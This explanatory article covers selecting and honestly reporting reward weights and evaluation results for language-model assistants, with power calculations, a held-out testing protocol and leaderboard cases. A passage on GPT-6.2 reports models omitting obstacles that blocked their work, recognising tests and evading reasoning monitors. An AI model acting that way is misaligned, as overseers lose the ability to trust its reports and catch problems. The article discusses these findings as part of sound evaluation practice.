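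For example, suppose the measured win rates in the fixed order are 55.1%, 53.0%, 51.7% and 52.6%. The first two settings clear the 52.0% mark. The third fails, so testing stops and the fourth is not approved, although it scored above the mark. If there are several floors, a setting has to pass all of them, so its overall p-value is the largest of the p-values for the separate floors.

The safety test in HC-RLHF works similarly, with a single candidate. All these guarantees apply to finished models and assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Another training run with the same reward weights could still produce a model that fails.

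### How many prompts a 2-point difference needs

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between two finished models, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If both models answer the same prompts,

prompts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / 2²

Here σ is the standard deviation, in points, of the difference between the two models' scores on the same prompt. The result depends heavily on σ. The last three rows below assume that each answer is either right or wrong and that both models are right about 70% of the time.

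| Assumption | σ | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores that differ little between the models | 20 | 785 |
| Right or wrong, correlation of 0.8 | 29 | 1,650 |
| Right or wrong, correlation of 0.5 | 46 | 4,120 |
| Right or wrong, different prompts for each model | 65 | 8,240 per model |

More is necessary if the claim is about the weights, because two runs with the same weights also differ. With n prompts and m training runs for each weighting,

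standard error² = σ² / n + 2r² / m

where r is the standard deviation between runs. (This is slightly cautious, because averaging over runs also reduces some of the noise in the first term.) Detecting 2 points requires a standard error of at most 0.71 points. If σ is 29 and r is 0.5 points, three runs for each weighting and about 2,450 prompts are enough. If r is 1 point, three runs can't be enough with any number of prompts, while six runs would need about 4,750. If r is 2 points, each weighting needs at least 16 runs.

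### A protocol for the Bellevue assistant

The following plan combines these pieces to test whether new reward weights would beat the team's current ones, λ = 0 for detail and μ = 0.1 for helpfulness.

1. **Fix the goal.** The score is 0.6 × precision + 0.4 × coverage. There are two floors: a win rate of 50% against the current assistant, and admitting ignorance on 75% of questions that have no known answer. The team writes these down before training anything.
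2. **Fix the settings.** It combines three values of λ (0, 0.01 and 0.03) with four of μ (0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), which gives 12 settings including the current one.
3. **Divide the prompts.** From real requests, grouped by topic, it puts 1,000 in a selection set and 2,500 in a held-out set. It adds unanswerable questions to both. Someone outside the project keeps the held-out prompts.
4. **Train and choose.** It trains each setting with three seeds, 36 runs in all, and averages the results. Among the settings with a measured win rate of at least 52% and at least 77% on the ignorance test, it picks the one with the highest score. The 2-point margins make a later failure less likely.
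5. **Train again.** It trains the chosen setting and the current one with three new seeds each. It decides in advance that the first new run of the chosen setting is the one it would release. If the 36 earlier runs varied by more than about 0.5 points, it adds runs or prompts.
6. **Test once.** A fact-checker built on a different language model, with a different search engine, grades the held-out answers. A different judge model decides the win rate. People also check 200 answers from each setting without knowing which is which.
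7. **Apply the rule.** The new weights win if their score is higher by a statistically significant margin and the run intended for release meets both floors with 95% confidence.

With 2,500 comparisons, a model needs a measured win rate of about 51.6% to meet the win-rate floor with this confidence. A model with a true win rate of 52.5% would pass about 80% of the time. Adding floors doesn't increase the risk of approving a model that violates one of them, because the model has to pass every test.

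The human check is too small to confirm a 2-point gain, but it could detect a difference of about 10 points in how often people find an answer acceptable, which is enough to expose a badly biased grader.

If the chosen setting fails, the team keeps its current weights and reports the failure. It can't then test the runner-up on the same prompts, since that would be using the held-out set to choose between settings. It could allow a second attempt by reserving another 2,500 prompts at the start and testing at the 2.5% level each time. If the two graders disagree about which setting is better, people have to find out why, and any new choice based on what they learn has to be tested on new held-out prompts.

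### Is it worth the trouble?

Training is the main cost. The final reinforcement learning run for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* took 65 hours on 8 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that is about $1,040, so the 42 runs in the protocol would cost about $44,000, not counting the graders. A team could save 16 runs by training each setting once and adding two more seeds only for the best four. The held-out test would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on how the team chose the weights.

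Setting prompts aside also leaves fewer for choosing the weights, but this makes the chosen weights only slightly worse. Suppose 12 settings have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors in their measured scores have a correlation of 0.8. The setting chosen on 1,000 prompts is on average 3.1 points better than a typical setting, compared with 3.0 points for one chosen on 500.

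Public held-out benchmarks are a more serious problem because they don't stay held out. *Tulu 3* included GPQA and AGIEval in its unseen suite, and a year later both appeared in Olmo 3's regular suite for evaluating trained assistants. Other developers can tune to a benchmark as soon as its questions are public. Private prompts from recent requests avoid this, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

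The strongest reason to doubt the need for held-out data is the evidence that tuning on the test set often inflates scores very little. Fregonara and colleagues, for example, measured only a tiny inflation on CIFAR-10. A team that compares a handful of settings on thousands of prompts may find that its score is less than a point lower on a random held-out split.

That is a reason not to rely on a random split, but not a reason to skip the other checks. The persona data in *Tulu 3* raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not raise scores on new types of instruction, and no split of IFEval would have revealed this. A team that can't run the whole protocol should therefore prioritize a different benchmark, a different grader and a few extra seeds over a random split of a large benchmark.

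## What an honest report of the trade-off contains

A reader who sees only a final score can't tell whether the team tried 5 settings or 500, or whether its weights improved one objective by damaging another. Including the following facts can prevent most of these misunderstandings.

| What to publish | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| The formula that combines the rewards, the reward weights and the normalization | What the weights did in training |
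| The versions of the graders, the judge prompts and the other test conditions | Whether a score changed because the test changed |
| The number of settings and training runs, the rule for choosing and the data used | How much luck the winning score may contain |
| The held-out result beside the selection result | How much of the gain survived |
| Every objective separately, with intervals, including those that got worse | What the gain cost and whether it could be noise |
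| The settings not chosen | Which other trade-offs were available |
| The scoring weights, who chose them, when and why | Whose priorities decided the winner |

### The formula and the test conditions

Reward weights mean little without the formula and the normalization, since both can change which answer wins and by how much.

Test conditions can change a score even more. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model used OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) that the model scored 63% with the benchmark's standard harness.

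OpenAI also revised several figures in the announcement within hours of publishing it. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, software and run. Chance could explain this change if the test had few items, but two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number. At a rate of 4.2%, the standard error with 200 items is 1.4 points, so a result of 2% on a second set of items would be unremarkable. The standard error falls to 0.3 points with 5,000 items, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

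Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common. He would like an industry norm that companies explain what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

### How many settings the team tried

Readers can roughly estimate the selection bias themselves, but only if they know how many settings the team tried and how many test questions it used.

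The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they released. In early 2025, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. The paper's conference version adds that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing a single model, which took second place.

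To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each version was slightly better on different benchmarks, as is often true of models trained with different reward weights.

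Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a provider exploits that noise by publishing the better score. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so picking the better of two identical models would add about 6 points on average, and picking the best of 27 would add about 22.

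More votes reduce this advantage. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and the selection bias formula gives a similar figure of about 14 points if there are no ties. Arena adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, because they work like held-out data. But if the score averages old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about 7.

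The larger gains in the paper's simulation are less reliable. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulated spread arbitrarily. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

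Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the results of every variant, with no option to withdraw them, and limit how many each company can test at once. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), still lets providers test several variants privately, and Arena shares those results only with the provider. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the bias, but readers still don't learn how many variants the provider tried.

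A report should also confirm that the tested model is the released one. In 2025, Meta denied inflating Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. When a company publishes a score before a model's official release, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical.

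### Reporting the score for a given search budget

A team can also show how much its result depends on the number of tries. Suppose Chen and colleagues had trained only some of their five settings, chosen at random, and kept the one with the highest win rate. Averaging the best win rate over all possible choices gives:

| Settings tried | Expected best win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% |
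| 3 | 52.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% |
| 5 | 54.4% |

A rival method that had only one try is fairly compared with 46.5%, not 54.4%. The table is still flawed because, for each figure, the same scores were used to choose a setting and to evaluate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim for a curve of expected performance on new data at each search budget. SIREN's intervals can cover several budgets at once.

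Even Fregonara and colleagues, who found that tuning on the test set often does little harm, want researchers to disclose it.

### Results for one model at a time

A table that lists the best result for each metric can combine scores that no single model achieved. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the highest precision (74.5%), the highest number of supported claims (44.2) and the highest win rate (54.4%) each came from a different setting.

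The same can happen when a model has several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long it works on an answer. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra announcement that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". This note helps, but the best level may differ between benchmarks, and choosing it by the reported score is another form of selection. A report on reward weights should give every result for the same model under the same conditions, and list other versions separately.

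The report should also include the objectives that got worse. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it published gains and regressions on the same day. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and cost less than a third as much to run. OpenAI also reported a 5.5-point lead over a competitor, Claude Fable 5.2, and noted that the competitor's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

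The regressions concerned honesty and safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* acknowledges that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists further problems from the system card. OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

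The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes these regressions, so readers don't have to find them in an appendix. The card also has a section on the omitted obstacles and a public change log. However, the summary describes the regressions in words, while the announcement gives the main gains as numbers. Putting both in one table would make the trade-off easier to judge.

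On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor. Mowshowitz argues that this may hide a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. An interval around the score would not reveal this problem, so a report should describe in words the known weaknesses of its tests.

When the score on an objective gets worse, a team should also check whether the grader is responsible. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that gpt-5.2-instant did worse than gpt-5.1-instant on a jailbreak test. OpenAI attributes some of the errors to the grader but says the rest appear to be a real regression on requests involving illicit activity.

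### How much the choice depends on the scoring weights

If each model has different strengths, readers need to know which priorities would change the winner. Chen and colleagues describe two settings as reasonable choices. Moving from their main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) to the alternative (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) adds 3.8 supported claims per answer, but costs 1.0 point of precision and 2.6 points of win rate. If points of precision and win rate count equally, the total cost is 3.6 points. The change then pays only if

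value of one more supported claim > 3.6 / 3.8 ≈ 0.95 points

But comparing only these two settings is misleading. The setting with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 has 15.2 more claims than the main model but scores 9.8 points lower, so it comes out ahead of the main model if a claim is worth more than 0.64 points. At 0.95 points per claim, it leads both "reasonable" settings by more than 4 points. A sensitivity statement should therefore cover every setting the team tried.

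The break-even values also depend on how much a point of win rate is worth. In this table, all values are in points of precision:

| Value of one point of win rate | The alternative beats the main model above | The main model loses first place above | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 per claim | 0.25 per claim | λ = 0.01, μ = 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 per claim | 0.64 per claim | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
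| 2 | 1.63 per claim | 1.22 per claim | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |

With equal weights on precision and win rate, an honest summary would be "Our main model ranks first if one more supported claim is worth less than about 0.64 points." Readers who value an extra supported claim more than that would know to look at another setting.

These values need intervals too. If precision and win rate each vary between training runs with an independent standard deviation of 1 point, the 3.6-point loss has a standard error of 2 points. The break-even value of 0.95 could then be between about 0 and 2, before counting the variation from which test questions were chosen.

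In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found that the more a public benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the more easily trivial changes alter the overall ranking. Allouah and Duchi describe a 2026 prototype of a leaderboard that lets users reweight groups of prompts and see the new ranking. A team that publishes the score on every objective for every setting also lets readers calculate an overall score with their own weights.

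The team should still state its own scoring weights, who chose them and when. Weights chosen before training can't have been picked to favor the winner. If the team chose them afterwards, readers should pay more attention to the break-even values than to the ranking.

### A disclosure for the Bellevue assistant

Suppose the team follows the protocol for held-out validation and its new weights pass. With invented results, its disclosure could look like this:

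- The score is 0.6 × precision + 0.4 × coverage. The product manager chose these weights before training, because users had complained more about false statements than about missing facts. The assistant also had to reach a 50% win rate against the current version and admit ignorance on 75% of unanswerable questions.
- The reward has the same formula as Chen and colleagues'. The training algorithm subtracts each group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. An appendix lists the versions and prompts of all graders.
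- The team trained 12 settings with three seeds each and graded them on 1,000 prompts. Seven settings met both floors with the required 2-point margin. Of these, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.2 had the highest score. The appendix gives the results of all 12.
- The team then trained the chosen and current settings again with three new seeds each, and tested them once on 2,500 held-out prompts and 500 unanswerable questions, using different graders.

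| | Current weights | New weights | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, selection set | 57.3 | 60.3 | +3.0 |
| Score, held-out set | 57.2 | 59.3 | +2.1 (+0.7 to +3.5) |
| Precision, held-out set | 68.0% | 67.2% | −0.8 (−2.4 to +0.8) |
| Coverage, held-out set | 41.0% | 47.5% | +6.5 (+4.5 to +8.5) |
| Admits not knowing, released run | 84% | 79% | −5 (−8 to −2) |
| Win rate, released run | 50% by definition | 52.9% | +2.9 (+0.9 to +4.9) |

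- The new assistant admits ignorance less often than the current one, although it still meets the floor.
- The new weights have the higher score as long as precision counts for less than 89% of it.
- The team did not test long conversations.

The 89% is the weight on precision at which the two settings tie. If w is that weight, the weighted loss in precision equals the weighted gain in coverage when 0.8w = 6.5(1 − w), so w is about 0.89.

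### Objections to publishing this much

A company that wants to keep its reward weights secret can still publish most of the list. Someone choosing an assistant needs its results on each objective, the number of settings tried and the held-out scores. They would learn little from the weights, since the same weights affected Qwen and DeepSeek very differently. But a team needs to publish its weights if it recommends them to others or claims that its method of choosing them works. The held-out prompts can stay private, as long as the team says how many there are and how it collected them.

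The objection that such a report would be too long is weaker, because the Bellevue disclosure fits on about a page and the details can go in an appendix. For readers who want one number, the headline can still give the held-out score of 59.3, as long as the score's formula and the drop in how often the model admits it doesn't know appear beside it.

Allouah and Duchi showed that publishing every objective's score while developers are still submitting models can also make a benchmark easier to overfit. A team can avoid this by publishing the detailed results only after its final test and using new held-out prompts for the next project. The problem is harder to avoid on a public leaderboard that reuses its hidden questions.

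Finally, readers may never notice if a team leaves out failed runs. Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of Arena comparisons to discover Meta's private variants. For the Bellevue assistant, the outsider who keeps the held-out prompts could also keep a dated copy of the plan and a log of every training run, then check both against the published disclosure.
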